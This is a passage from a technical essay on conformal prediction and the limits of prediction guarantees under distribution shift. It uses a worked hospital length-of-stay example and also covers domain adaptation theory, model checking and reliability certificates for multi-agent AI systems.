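Further assumptions make coverage for individuals possible. If stays follow a linear formula with normal noise of constant variance, the textbook interval for that model has exactly the stated coverage at every x. The method in *Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each input and finds the fraction U of this distribution that lies below the actual outcome. It then uses |U − ½| in place of the error. If the estimates are right, U is uniform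 between 0 and 1 for every kind of patient, so a single threshold works for all of them. Coverage is approximately right for each input when the estimates are accurate and come from large samples, and it is still right on average when the estimates are bad, provided the data are exchangeable.

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested their method on daily stock returns. When recent prices had been volatile, ordinary 90 per cent conformal intervals contained the actual return only about 50 per cent of the time, while the coverage of their method stayed close to 90 per cent at all levels of volatility.

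### Coverage with one calibration sample

The 90 per cent is also an average over calibration samples. If patients are i.i.d. and no two errors are tied, we can calculate how coverage varies from one sample to another. For each calibration error, the fraction of future patients with smaller errors is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and these fractions are independent. The coverage is the 900th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points.

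Coverage will be between about 88 and 92 per cent in 95 per cent of calibration samples, and below 90 per cent in roughly half of them. A hospital that wants to be 95 per cent sure of at least 90 per cent coverage can use about the 915th smallest error instead of the 900th.

This result requires i.i.d. patients, and exchangeability is not enough. Suppose the 1,000 errors are the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in random order. They are exchangeable, and before calibration the interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing the new patient's stay. But the 999 calibration errors determine the new patient's error, because it is the one number missing from them. Given those errors, coverage is 100 per cent if the missing number is 900 or less and zero otherwise. Vovk uses such a random ordering as an example of data that are exchangeable but do not look i.i.d. at all.

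Full conformal prediction can fail in this respect even with i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which the method covers no future patients in nearly 10 per cent of large samples. Average coverage is still 90 per cent because the method covers nearly all future patients in the other samples. They note that common scores may perform much better, but no theorem guarantees this for every score.

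### Which valid methods are conformal?

Conformal prediction can use any *score* that measures how poorly a candidate outcome fits the other data, not just the size of the error. Tibshirani and colleagues show that any method with the stated coverage under every exchangeable distribution must be a conformal method with some score. They present this *universality* theorem as a known result and give a new, simpler proof.

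If any 1,000 records are put in random order, they are exchangeable, so any method with 90 per cent coverage can miss the last stay in at most 10 per cent of the orders. Each order can be given a score of 1 if the method misses the last stay and 0 if it does not. Conformal prediction with this score rejects a candidate if at most 10 per cent of the orders score at least as high as the observed one. It therefore rejects every candidate that the original method rejects. It keeps all the others, because every order scores at least 0, so it gives the same result as the original method.

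Anyone who assumes only exchangeability therefore has no alternative to conformal prediction, but still has to choose which score to use. Methods that assume more need not be conformal. For example, the textbook interval for a linear formula with normal noise has guaranteed coverage only if its statistical model is correct.

Even the i.i.d. assumption allows some methods that are not conformal. Suppose a hospital predicts that the second of two patients will stay beyond a week if and only if the first did. If the patients are i.i.d. and each has a probability p of a long stay, the prediction is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is always at least 50 per cent. But if exactly one of them stays long, and each is equally likely to be that patient, the pair is exchangeable and the prediction is always wrong. The method therefore has at least 50 per cent coverage for all i.i.d. pairs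 but is not conformal. Vovk reviews a theorem by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman which shows that such methods have only a limited advantage, because any method that is valid for i.i.d. data can be turned into a conformal one without much loss of precision.

Tibshirani and colleagues also show that, for i.i.d. data with conditional density p(y | x), conformal prediction with the score 1/p(y | x) and random tie-breaking gives the smallest prediction sets on average among all methods that have the stated coverage under every exchangeable distribution. Similar results had appeared before, some only for very large samples. Since nobody knows p, the hospital must estimate it. A good statistical model therefore makes the prediction sets smaller, although conformal prediction doesn't need one for its coverage.

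The shortest intervals are not the fairest ones. For the planned and emergency admissions above, the three ways of choosing the intervals compare as follows:

| Method | Half-width in days (planned / emergency) | Coverage (planned / emergency) | Average full width in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for everyone | 2.3 / 2.3 | 98% / 58% | 4.7 |
| Separate calibration | 1.6 / 4.8 | 90% / 90% | 4.5 |
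| Score 1/p(y \| x) | 1.9 / 3.3 | 94% / 75% | 4.3 |

The optimal score gives narrower intervals by covering fewer emergency patients, for whom each extra percentage point of coverage adds more days to the interval. A hospital that cares about equal protection should accept the slightly wider intervals from separate calibration.

### Is 90 per cent coverage a 90 per cent belief?

A Bayesian predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible length of stay, and the hospital can update it or use it to compare decisions. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, argue that a conformal interval is instead the output of a calibrated rule and in general cannot serve as a coherent state of belief.

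They argue that a patient's interval can depend on who the other patients are. Suppose emergencies rise from 20 to 50 per cent of admissions, in both the calibration sample and future use, while the distribution of stays within each group remains the same. With a single width for everyone, the half-width must rise from 2.3 to 3.7 days. Planned admissions then get much wider intervals, although their likely stays have not changed. A Bayesian forecast from a correct statistical model of stays given the inputs would not widen in this way.

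Another argument concerns what happens when someone reads the guarantee as a belief after seeing the data. With one calibration patient and no inputs, "the second stay will be no longer than the first" is a conformal prediction with 50 per cent coverage. Now suppose the hospital believes, whatever the length of the first stay, that the second has a 50 per cent chance of being longer. For any number of days c, the probability that the first stay exceeds c and the second is longer still is then half the probability that the first exceeds c. By exchangeability, the same holds with the patients swapped. Adding the two, and ignoring ties, gives

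P(both stays exceed c) = P(the first stay exceeds c).

So whenever the first stay exceeds c, the second must exceed c too. Since this holds for every c, the second stay can never be shorter than the first. This contradicts the 50 per cent chance that it is shorter, so no ordinary exchangeable distribution can express the hospital's belief.

Datta and colleagues state the general result for n past observations, which divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. The statistician Bruce Hill studied a rule that gives the next observation an equal chance of falling into each gap. He showed that someone can follow this rule at every sample size only by giving up countable additivity, the axiom for adding the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events. David Lane and William Sudderth showed that under such beliefs, some event also has a probability lower than its conditional probability in every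 one of a complete list of exclusive cases. A person with these beliefs would accept a collection of bets that together guarantee a loss, known as a *Dutch book*.

Datta and colleagues also prove that a given conformal method agrees with Bayesian prediction only on a *meagre* set, which is small in a topological sense. This result seems less informative, because their proof shows that the conformal method's predictive rules already form a meagre set, since the method discards some of the data. It does not show that the two kinds of prediction differ much in practice.

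A frequentist can answer that conformal prediction does not guarantee coherent beliefs. It guarantees only that, before anyone sees either stay, the second has a 50 per cent chance of being longer than the first under every exchangeable distribution without ties. After a first stay of 300 days, the chance of a longer one is presumably far below 50 per cent, which is consistent with the guarantee. Datta and colleagues largely agree. They write that the incoherence concerns the beliefs people build from conformal sets, not the sets' coverage, and that they do not regard the method as invalid.

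This answer seems right, but it limits how the hospital can use the interval. Once a nurse notes that the new patient is an emergency admission, the relevant coverage in the earlier example is 58 per cent, and the overall guarantee gives no rule for updating the interval. Coherence does not guarantee coverage either. The Bayesian hospital that assumed a standard deviation of 1 day instead of 2 had coherent beliefs, but its 95 per cent intervals contained only 67 per cent of stays.

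Datta and colleagues recommend using a probability model for updating and decisions, and adding conformal calibration only as a final safeguard. For example, a hospital could update its Bayesian forecast each day of a patient's stay. Before issuing an interval on the third day, it would calibrate the interval on the third-day forecasts for earlier patients who were still in hospital that day.

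## What survives when future data differ from past data?

The conformal guarantee holds only for patients who are exchangeable with the calibration patients. Recall the hospital whose intervals, all of the same width, contained 98 per cent of planned stays and 58 per cent of emergency stays. Now suppose that a neighbouring emergency department closes after the calibration, and emergencies rise from 20 per cent of admissions to half. Coverage falls from 90 per cent to

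0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%.

The predictor and the patients in each group are the same as before, and only the groups' proportions have changed. We write P for the distribution of past cases and Q for the distribution of cases the predictor is used on.

### Three kinds of shift

The new mix is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs x changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given x does not. This shift affects error rates as well as coverage. If a predictor of stays over a week is wrong about 5 per cent of planned admissions and 25 per cent of emergencies, its risk is 9 per cent with the old mix and 15 per cent with the new one. A test on 2,000 old records would estimate the old risk to within 3 points, but the hospital now needs to know the new risk. The bounds for classes of rules and for neural networks fail in the same way, because they also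 limit the risk under P.

Guarantees that hold separately for each kind of patient survive covariate shift. For example, calibrating separately for planned and emergency admissions gives 90 per cent coverage for any mix of the two. A correct statistical model of length of stay given the inputs also remains correct. If the model is misspecified, the version that fitted past patients best may not fit future patients best, because the best fit depends on which patients are common. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship follows the curve best where most of the patients are.

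Predictors may lose some accuracy between hospitals because the mix of patients differs. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores how much each patient at an outside hospital differs from the patients used to develop the predictor. Prediction error rose with this score in every setting, though more steeply at some hospitals than at others.

In *label shift*, the distribution of outcomes changes, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose 40 per cent of patients stay longer than a week, and 80 per cent of them arrive with a fever, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A feverish patient then has a 73 per cent chance of a long stay. If the share of long stays rises to 60 per cent, that chance becomes 86 per cent, so a forecast of 73 per cent is no longer calibrated. Average coverage can fail too, but prediction sets that the hospital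 calibrated separately for long and short stays still contain the right answer for 90 per cent of each group.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how calibration can be lost when the data source changes. Five predictors of kidney disease ranked patients perfectly on test data from their original source, where 62.5 per cent of patients had the disease, and recalibration reduced their calibration error there to zero. The error rose on 100 patients from another source, of whom 23.7 per cent had the disease. The lower prevalence could have contributed to this increase, but so could missing inputs, because the new data lacked 7 of the 24.

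The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which researchers often call *concept shift*. If a rehabilitation unit closes and every planned patient stays two days longer than before, a predictor that was right on average for these patients is now two days too low on average. Intervals calibrated separately for planned admissions then cover 36 per cent of their stays instead of 90. Concept shift can break every guarantee described so far, including that of a statistical model that used to be correct, and it may not show in the patients' records at admission. The predictor may even cause the shift, which Grote and colleagues discuss as *performativity*. For example, staff who see a forecast of a long stay might arrange home care early and so shorten the stay.

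### How far can coverage fall?

A simple bound covers all three kinds of shift. Once the hospital has calibrated its intervals, let A be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which the interval for x contains y. Coverage is the probability of A, which is P(A) for past cases and Q(A) for future ones. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

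TV(P, Q) = max over all events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Since A is one such event, Q(A) is at least P(A) − TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration samples gives

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

By the same argument, an error rate can rise by at most TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the past and future distributions. If the share of emergencies rises from 20 to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.3, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 60 per cent.

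Actual coverage is 78 per cent, well above the bound of 60 per cent, because the bound allows for much worse changes. Coverage would fall to 60 per cent if 30 per cent of the patients, all with stays that the intervals contained, were replaced by patients whose stays the intervals always miss. The change in patient mix can't lower coverage that far, because no kind of patient becomes more than 2.5 times as common as before. The share of misses can therefore rise from 10 per cent to at most 25 per cent.

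Coverage also depends only on the sizes of the errors, so we can compare the old and new distributions of errors instead of whole records. In the hospital example, the total variation distance between these error distributions is 0.14, so coverage is guaranteed to be at least 76 per cent. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the fractions of old and new errors below it. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, though the two are equal here.

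These distances can be large in practice. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks disrupted by COVID-19. In the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new scores was 0.68 to 0.96. A distance of 0.68 lowers guaranteed coverage from 90 per cent to 22 per cent, and a distance of 0.96 lowers it to zero. Under other shifts, coverage falls by less than the bound allows. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model to 88 per cent coverage on school mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. Coverage stayed well above the total variation bound even on a set of very difficult science questions.

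### Reweighting the calibration sample

A hospital that knows the new mix can restore 90 per cent coverage if outcomes within each group have not changed. Emergencies are now 2.5 times as common as in the calibration sample (0.5/0.2), and planned admissions are 0.625 times as common (0.5/0.8). The hospital weights each calibration patient and the new patient by the ratio for their group, and treats the new patient's unknown error as infinite. It then chooses the smallest threshold for which patients with errors at or below it have at least 90 per cent of the total weight.

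To see why this works, imagine the records of the 999 calibration patients and the new patient in a pile, with nothing to show which is the new one. Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. If the records are independent, the probability that record zᵢ is the new one is proportional to

q(zᵢ) · (product of p(zⱼ) over all the other records) = [q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ)] · (product of p(zⱼ) over all the records).

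The last product is the same whichever record is new, so each record's probability of being the new one is proportional to q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ). Each emergency record is therefore four times as likely to be the new one as each planned record. The records with errors up to the weighted threshold together have at least 90 per cent of the probability, so the new patient's record is among them with at least that probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any shift with a known ratio, as long as Q gives no probability to cases that are impossible under P.

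The half-width rises from 2.3 to 3.7 days, and the intervals contain almost all planned stays and 80 per cent of emergency stays. If the hospital expected emergencies to be 40 per cent of admissions but they were actually 50 per cent, coverage would be about 87.5 per cent.

Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the inputs, which the hospital can observe before the new patients go home. Under label shift, it depends only on the outcome, but the hospital can still estimate it without new outcomes. In the fever example, if the share of patients with a fever rises from 44 to 56 per cent, the new share s of long stays must satisfy 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.56, so s is 60 per cent. Both calculations assume that only one thing has changed. For a general shift, the ratio depends on inputs and outcomes together, and the hospital cannot estimate it from new inputs alone.

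Reweighting also uses the data less efficiently. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 800 planned and 200 emergency patients, it is 640. The problem becomes severe when cases like the new ones are rare in the archive. If only 4 of the 999 calibration patients were emergencies, a new emergency patient would carry 11 per cent of the total weight, so the 90 per cent interval would be infinite. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), weighted conformal prediction was valid in principle for the milder shifts, but it gave no interval for up to 76 per cent of cases.

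### Gradual change and dependence

The proof of reweighting needs a known ratio and independent records. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that needs neither. The hospital fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration patient in advance, for example by giving recent patients more weight, and uses a weighted threshold as before. Let Z be the whole sequence of records, ending with the new patient, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after patient i and the new patient swap places. Write R(Z) for the list of errors. Then

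coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1). For exchangeable data the sum is zero, so the weights cost no coverage. Otherwise, the loss is small if the patients with large weights are nearly interchangeable with the new one.

If the records are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of patient i's record and the new patient's. Suppose the distribution drifts gradually, by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one patient to the next. With 1,000 calibration patients and equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10 points. If the weights instead shrink by 1 per cent for each step into the past, coverage could fall by at most 2 points. If the distribution changes suddenly after calibration, the factor of two makes this result weaker than the simple bound. In the hospital example, it guarantees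 only 39 per cent coverage, while the simple bound guarantees 60 per cent.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90 per cent target, the ordinary method covered 85.2 per cent of outcomes, and giving recent records more weight raised this to 89 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9 per cent. Coverage fell further in an experiment on the 2020 US presidential election, where intervals based on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone covered the change in Democratic votes in 74.3 per cent of the other 1,957 counties.

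The bound requires no assumption about the data, but it is useful only if there is reason to think the distances are small. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the new case comes from a distribution unlike any earlier one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Guarantees for any data distribution

This seems to conflict with the title of a paper by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. Their theorem extends the argument about the pile of records to any joint density f of the whole sequence. Given the pile, the probability that record zᵢ is the new one is

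(sum of f over all orders that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orders).

For example, suppose the pile contains a 3-day stay and a 9-day stay, one of which is the new stay. Stays are getting longer, so "3 then 9" is three times as likely as "9 then 3", and the new stay is the 9-day one with probability 75 per cent. Exchangeability only makes all the orders equally likely, so weighting the stays by these probabilities instead gives the promised coverage without it.

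The theorem shows that a valid method exists for each distribution, but the method may differ between distributions. Prinster and colleagues identify two obstacles to using the theorem in practice. First, to compute the weights, the hospital must know the relative probability of every order of its records, and with 1,000 records the number of orders has 2,568 digits. Second, a hospital that knew f completely could calculate the distribution of the new patient's stay directly, without calibration.

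The result is useful when the weights can be computed from partial knowledge of f. If an algorithm chooses which cases to examine next, the distribution of inputs depends on earlier results, so the data are not exchangeable. But the algorithm's choice probabilities are known, and the unknown relation between inputs and outcomes cancels out of the weights if it stays fixed. Prinster and colleagues applied this to algorithms that design proteins in several rounds, using an approximation to keep the computation manageable. In their experiments with a neural network, versions of the method that accounted for three or four rounds kept coverage at the target over ten rounds, while simpler methods fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinite.

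### Error rates in a new setting

The total variation bound on error rates has two weaknesses. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a limited sample of an arbitrary distribution, and it takes account of changes that make no difference to any predictor in the class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that depends on the hypothesis class H. For yes-or-no predictions, every h in H satisfies

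R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + λ.

The term R_P(h) is the risk on past cases, which the hospital can estimate from its archive. D measures how much the two populations differ, based on how often rules in H disagree. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of patients under P and some fraction under Q, and D is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. For thresholds on temperature, two rules disagree about patients whose temperatures lie between the two thresholds, so D is the largest change in the share of patients within any temperature range. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) for any single rule h* in H.

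The bound follows from three inequalities. If h is wrong about a patient, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which the rules disagree under Q. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate under P by at most D. When the two rules disagree about a patient, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreement rate under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

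If the risk on past patients is 9 per cent, D is 12 points and λ is 5 per cent, the new risk is at most 26 per cent. The hospital can estimate D from the inputs alone if the class has finite VC dimension, but it must add a margin for sampling error. For temperature thresholds and 10,000 records from each population, the paper's formula adds 19 points at 95 per cent confidence.

The hospital cannot estimate λ without outcomes from the new setting. In an extreme case, the new patients have the same records as the old ones, but records that used to mean a long stay now mean a short one, and vice versa. D is then zero, but every prediction that was right for a given record is now wrong, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

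### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can, in general, use the new patients' records to avoid the terms D and λ. The result concerns learners that see past cases with outcomes and new cases without them. By the bound above, learning from the past cases succeeds if D and λ are both small. If only one is small, every learner can fail, even under the assumption of covariate shift.

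The paper's counterexample for a small D can be adapted to the hospital. A laboratory reports a blood measurement to many decimal places, and the last digit is always odd for past patients and always even for new ones. All the past patients left within a week. The two sets of measurements are otherwise spread over the same range, so thresholds hardly distinguish them and D is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no value occurs in both sets to contradict it. But the data are equally consistent with all the new patients leaving early and with all of them staying long. Whatever rule the learner chooses, its error rates under these two possibilities add up to 100 per cent, so it is wrong about at least half of the new patients in one of them.

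Reweighting can also make predictions worse. Suppose past patients have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with scores from 70 to 90 left within a week while everyone else stayed longer. The learner chooses among rules of the form "long stay if the score is below t". The best threshold for the past data is 70, which is wrong only about the tenth of patients with scores above 90. Now suppose the new patients all have scores above 90. Reweighting gives more weight to past patients with similar scores, who stayed long, and moves the threshold to 100. The reweighted rule is then right about every new patient if they all stay long, and the original rule is right about every one if they all leave within a week. The past data and the new patients' scores are the same in both cases, so the only reason to prefer the reweighted rule is the assumption that outcomes for a given score have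 not changed.

High-dimensional patient records raise a problem similar to the one in the example with odd and even digits, because practically no new patient matches an old one exactly. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of records required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of these records can be unlabelled ones from the new population, so unlabelled data can help a great deal when suitable assumptions link the two populations.

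A popular approach trains a neural network to convert the inputs into a representation in which old and new cases look alike. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed with a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* that this does not guarantee accurate predictions on new cases, even when the error on past cases is low. For instance, the network might match the old hospital's short-stay ward with the new hospital's long-stay ward, so that the representations look the same but the predictions for the new hospital are wrong.

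Real shifts can also be undetectable from the inputs. The engineering benchmark mentioned above concludes that these are the most dangerous shifts for a predictor in use. On its air-quality measurements, coverage fell in the first weeks of use and stayed low.

### Predictors that agree on past data

A learner can also fail in a new setting because the past data do not determine which predictor it should return. Suppose that in the past data every emergency patient has both a high lactate level and a bed on ward E, and no other patient has either. A predictor based on lactate and one based on the ward then make the same predictions for every past patient, so no test on held-out records can distinguish them. At a hospital that uses ward E for minor surgery, only the lactate predictor may still work. In the bound above, if two predictors never disagree under P but disagree about 40 per cent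 of patients under Q, then D is at least 40 points.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with equally good scores on held-out data. They trained predictors for images, medical scans, text and hospital records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. They then ran stress tests on specially chosen cases, such as particular groups of patients or altered images. In every application, predictors with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on these tests.

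Underspecification differs from a flaw that improves accuracy on the training distribution. In one study of skin lesions, a network relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor for the training distribution had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not have solved the problem. With underspecification, a predictor without the flaw may be equally accurate on held-out data, but the held-out score cannot be used to identify it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires, and suggest that enforcing it need not reduce held-out accuracy.

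Some other predictors in medicine also depend on doctors' judgements. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows that a predictor can become better at forecasting an event while giving its signal only after clinicians have begun to recognise the problem. The paper also discusses an early predictor of sepsis from the software company Epic. Epic reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the predictor would rank a patient with sepsis above one without, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found a probability of 0.63.

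Choosing among predictors by their scores on past data can help or harm. In the engineering benchmark, the researchers used past data to select the settings of a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from similar cases. After the shift, this choice reduced the coverage of its conformal intervals from 100 to 54 per cent on one dataset and raised it from 25 to 72 per cent on another.

### Guarantees for a chosen set of shifts

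If the hospital cannot predict the new distribution, it can choose a set of possible ones and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. Such a guarantee is called *distributionally robust*. For example, the total variation bound implies that intervals calibrated to 95 per cent coverage will cover at least 90 per cent under every distribution within a distance of 0.05. To guarantee 90 per cent coverage for a distance of 0.1 or more, the hospital would have to calibrate to 100 per cent, which would make the intervals infinite.

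Other sets allow larger changes. If no kind of case becomes more than 2.5 times as common, the rate of misses grows by at most that factor, so calibrating to 96 per cent is enough. The half-width is then 3.7 days, about the same as with reweighting, and the hospital does not need to know which patients will become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version for covariate shift in which the user lists the possible weight functions and uses the largest resulting threshold. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead limit how far the inputs can move within each class of outcome.

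Suppose the hospital assumes only that emergencies will make up between 20 and 60 per cent of admissions. Intervals with a half-width of 4.0 days give at least 90 per cent coverage throughout this range. If the share stays at 20 per cent, coverage is 97 per cent and the intervals are wider than necessary. If it rises to 80 per cent, coverage drops to 87 per cent. If emergencies stay at 20 per cent but planned patients start to stay four days longer than forecast, coverage drops to 57 per cent, because the hospital allowed only for changes in the mix of emergency and planned admissions.

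*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers on changing mixtures of 26 groups of cases. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixtures. A method that calibrated for the worst group met the target for every mixture but was overly cautious, covering far more cases than necessary. Three methods that adapted to the mixture also met the target, and their coverage varied less than the standard method's.

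Robust predictors can lose accuracy more slowly but start out less accurate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained clinical predictors on records from one American hospital system and tested them at another. A method that optimised for the worst case had the slowest long-term decline, losing 1.77 per cent of its performance over eight years, but it had the poorest worst-case performance when newly trained. The paper's method, designed to balance current performance against future drift, lost 2.64 per cent over two years, while a predictor trained only on records from the target year lost 11.5 per cent.

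## Can the assumptions be tested on the data?

A test can reject an assumption about the data, but it cannot confirm that the assumption will hold for future patients. To test a set of distributions, the hospital chooses in advance an event that is very improbable under all of them, and rejects the set if the event occurs. Vovk calls this Cournot's principle. If the event does not occur, the assumption may be true, or it may be false in a way that has little effect on the event's probability. Even an assumption that is true of the archive may fail for next month's patients, whose records are not yet available.

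Some false assumptions are impossible to reject from the archive. In the influenza example, records from a single winter look exactly like i.i.d. draws, yet intervals calibrated on them may fail the next winter if the influenza is more severe. The general reason, given by Vovk, is that an event that is improbable under every distribution in a set is also improbable under every mixture of them. Infinite exchangeable sequences are mixtures of i.i.d. ones, so no test can reject one assumption without rejecting the other. This does not hold for finite sequences. A test could reject i.i.d. sampling for the earlier random ordering of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, because i.i.d. draws would almost certainly contain repeats.

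### Comparing the data with simulations

A common way to check a statistical model is to simulate data from it and see whether they resemble the real data. In a *posterior predictive check*, the hospital draws θ from its posterior, simulates an archive of the same size from p_θ, and repeats this many times. It also chooses a statistic T, such as the longest stay, and computes

p = P(T(simulated archive) > T(real archive)).

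If p is close to 0 or 1, the fitted statistical model would rarely produce an archive like the real one in this respect.

A check can miss a wrong assumption if T is poorly chosen. The hospital that assumed a standard deviation of 1 day when the true figure was 2 would find the error by checking the standard deviation, because most simulated archives of 100 records have one between 0.86 and 1.14 days. A check on the average stay would miss the error, because the posterior has already adjusted to the real average, so p is 50 per cent however wrong the standard deviation is. The two-ward hospital's model with a single σ would pass a check on the overall spread of stays around the ward averages but fail a check on the ratio between the two wards' spreads, which is 3.4 in the real data and between about 0.8 and 1.2 in simulations with 100 patients per ward. Frazier and Wang's check of a simulation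 rule is a test of the same kind.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that statisticians discover their mistakes through such checks, not through Bayes' rule. Updating only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some, so it cannot lead to a distribution that nobody included. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not easily fix this, because the hospital would have to state how probable its records are under that hypothesis.

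Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first statistical model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. The researchers then let the effect vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election they enlarged the model to get estimates for ethnic groups as well, and it also failed its checks.

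Gelman and Shalizi assume that their statistical models are false and that enough data would reject any of them. They check a model to find errors that would spoil a particular conclusion. Passing a check is informative only if the model would probably have failed it had the error been present. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property severity. By this standard, the check on the average stay provides no evidence about the standard deviation. Some statisticians object that posterior predictive checks generally have too little power. Gelman and Shalizi leave that dispute open, but note that both sides want a way to reject a statistical model without first having a better one.

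### A certificate that got worse with more data

Sometimes the available data contain no sign of the error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) studies this problem for systems of several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Engineers often estimate the reliability of such a system by multiplying the success rates of its components, which assumes that the components fail independently. In 6,000 runs with two agents that used the same language model, one agent failed in 39 per cent of runs and the other in 37 per cent. If they had failed independently, both would have failed in about 15 per cent of runs, but both failed in 36 per cent.

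One possible repair is to estimate the dependence with a statistical model. The researchers tested this in a simulation with three components that each succeed in 60 per cent of runs. They wanted to calculate a *certificate*, a number that in 95 per cent of repetitions should lie below the true probability that all three succeed. They assumed that one normally distributed hidden factor, which could represent task difficulty, explains all the dependence. They used only the success rates of single components and pairs, and set the margin of error with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled data.

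In one version of the simulation, this statistical model was correct, and all three components succeeded together with probability 39.2 per cent. In the other version it was wrong, and the probability was 33.0 per cent, but the success rates of single components and pairs were the same as before. Over 200 repetitions at each sample size, the certificate was below the true probability this often:

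| Runs | Correct dependence model | Wrong dependence model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The estimate approaches 39.2 per cent in both versions, because it uses the same success rates. In the second version this is 6.2 points too high, and more runs only shrink the margin that the certificate subtracts, in proportion to 1/√n. A margin of 5 points at 250 runs, for example, would be 1.8 points at 2,000. With few runs, the margin and random variation together often bring the certificate below the true value, but with many runs they almost never do. In the earlier example with the wrong standard deviation, the estimate approached the right value and only its stated uncertainty was wrong, so coverage did not collapse.

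The fit did not reveal the error because the wrong statistical model reproduced every success rate used to fit it. The error shows only in the results for all three components together. In the second version, no run ever has exactly one success, whereas the fitted model predicts this outcome in 18.5 per cent of runs. A predictive check on 250 complete runs would therefore compare about 46 predicted runs of this kind with none observed. But an engineer who knows only the success rates for single components and pairs cannot count these runs, and no test on those rates can detect the error.

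Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a safer certificate, which is the lowest probability that all components succeed under any joint distribution compatible with the measured rates, allowing for sampling error. This certificate was below the true value in all 1,600 repetitions, though it still assumes i.i.d. runs. On 717 real runs of four agents, it certified a success rate of at least 25 per cent from the rates for single components and pairs, and at least 41 per cent with the rates for groups of three added. The observed rate was 53 per cent. Measuring more combinations therefore tightened the certificate in a way that repeating the same measurements could not.

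### Betting against exchangeability

A hospital that uses a predictor needs to keep checking whether new patients are exchangeable with earlier ones. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) reviews the known methods for doing this as data arrive. They all use conformal prediction.

When a patient goes home, the hospital computes the error of the forecast and then a *conformal p-value*, the share of all patients so far, including this one, whose errors are at least as large. If the patients are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and suspects that errors are growing, which would make small p-values more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple bet that multiplies the gambler's capital after each patient by

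(1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2),

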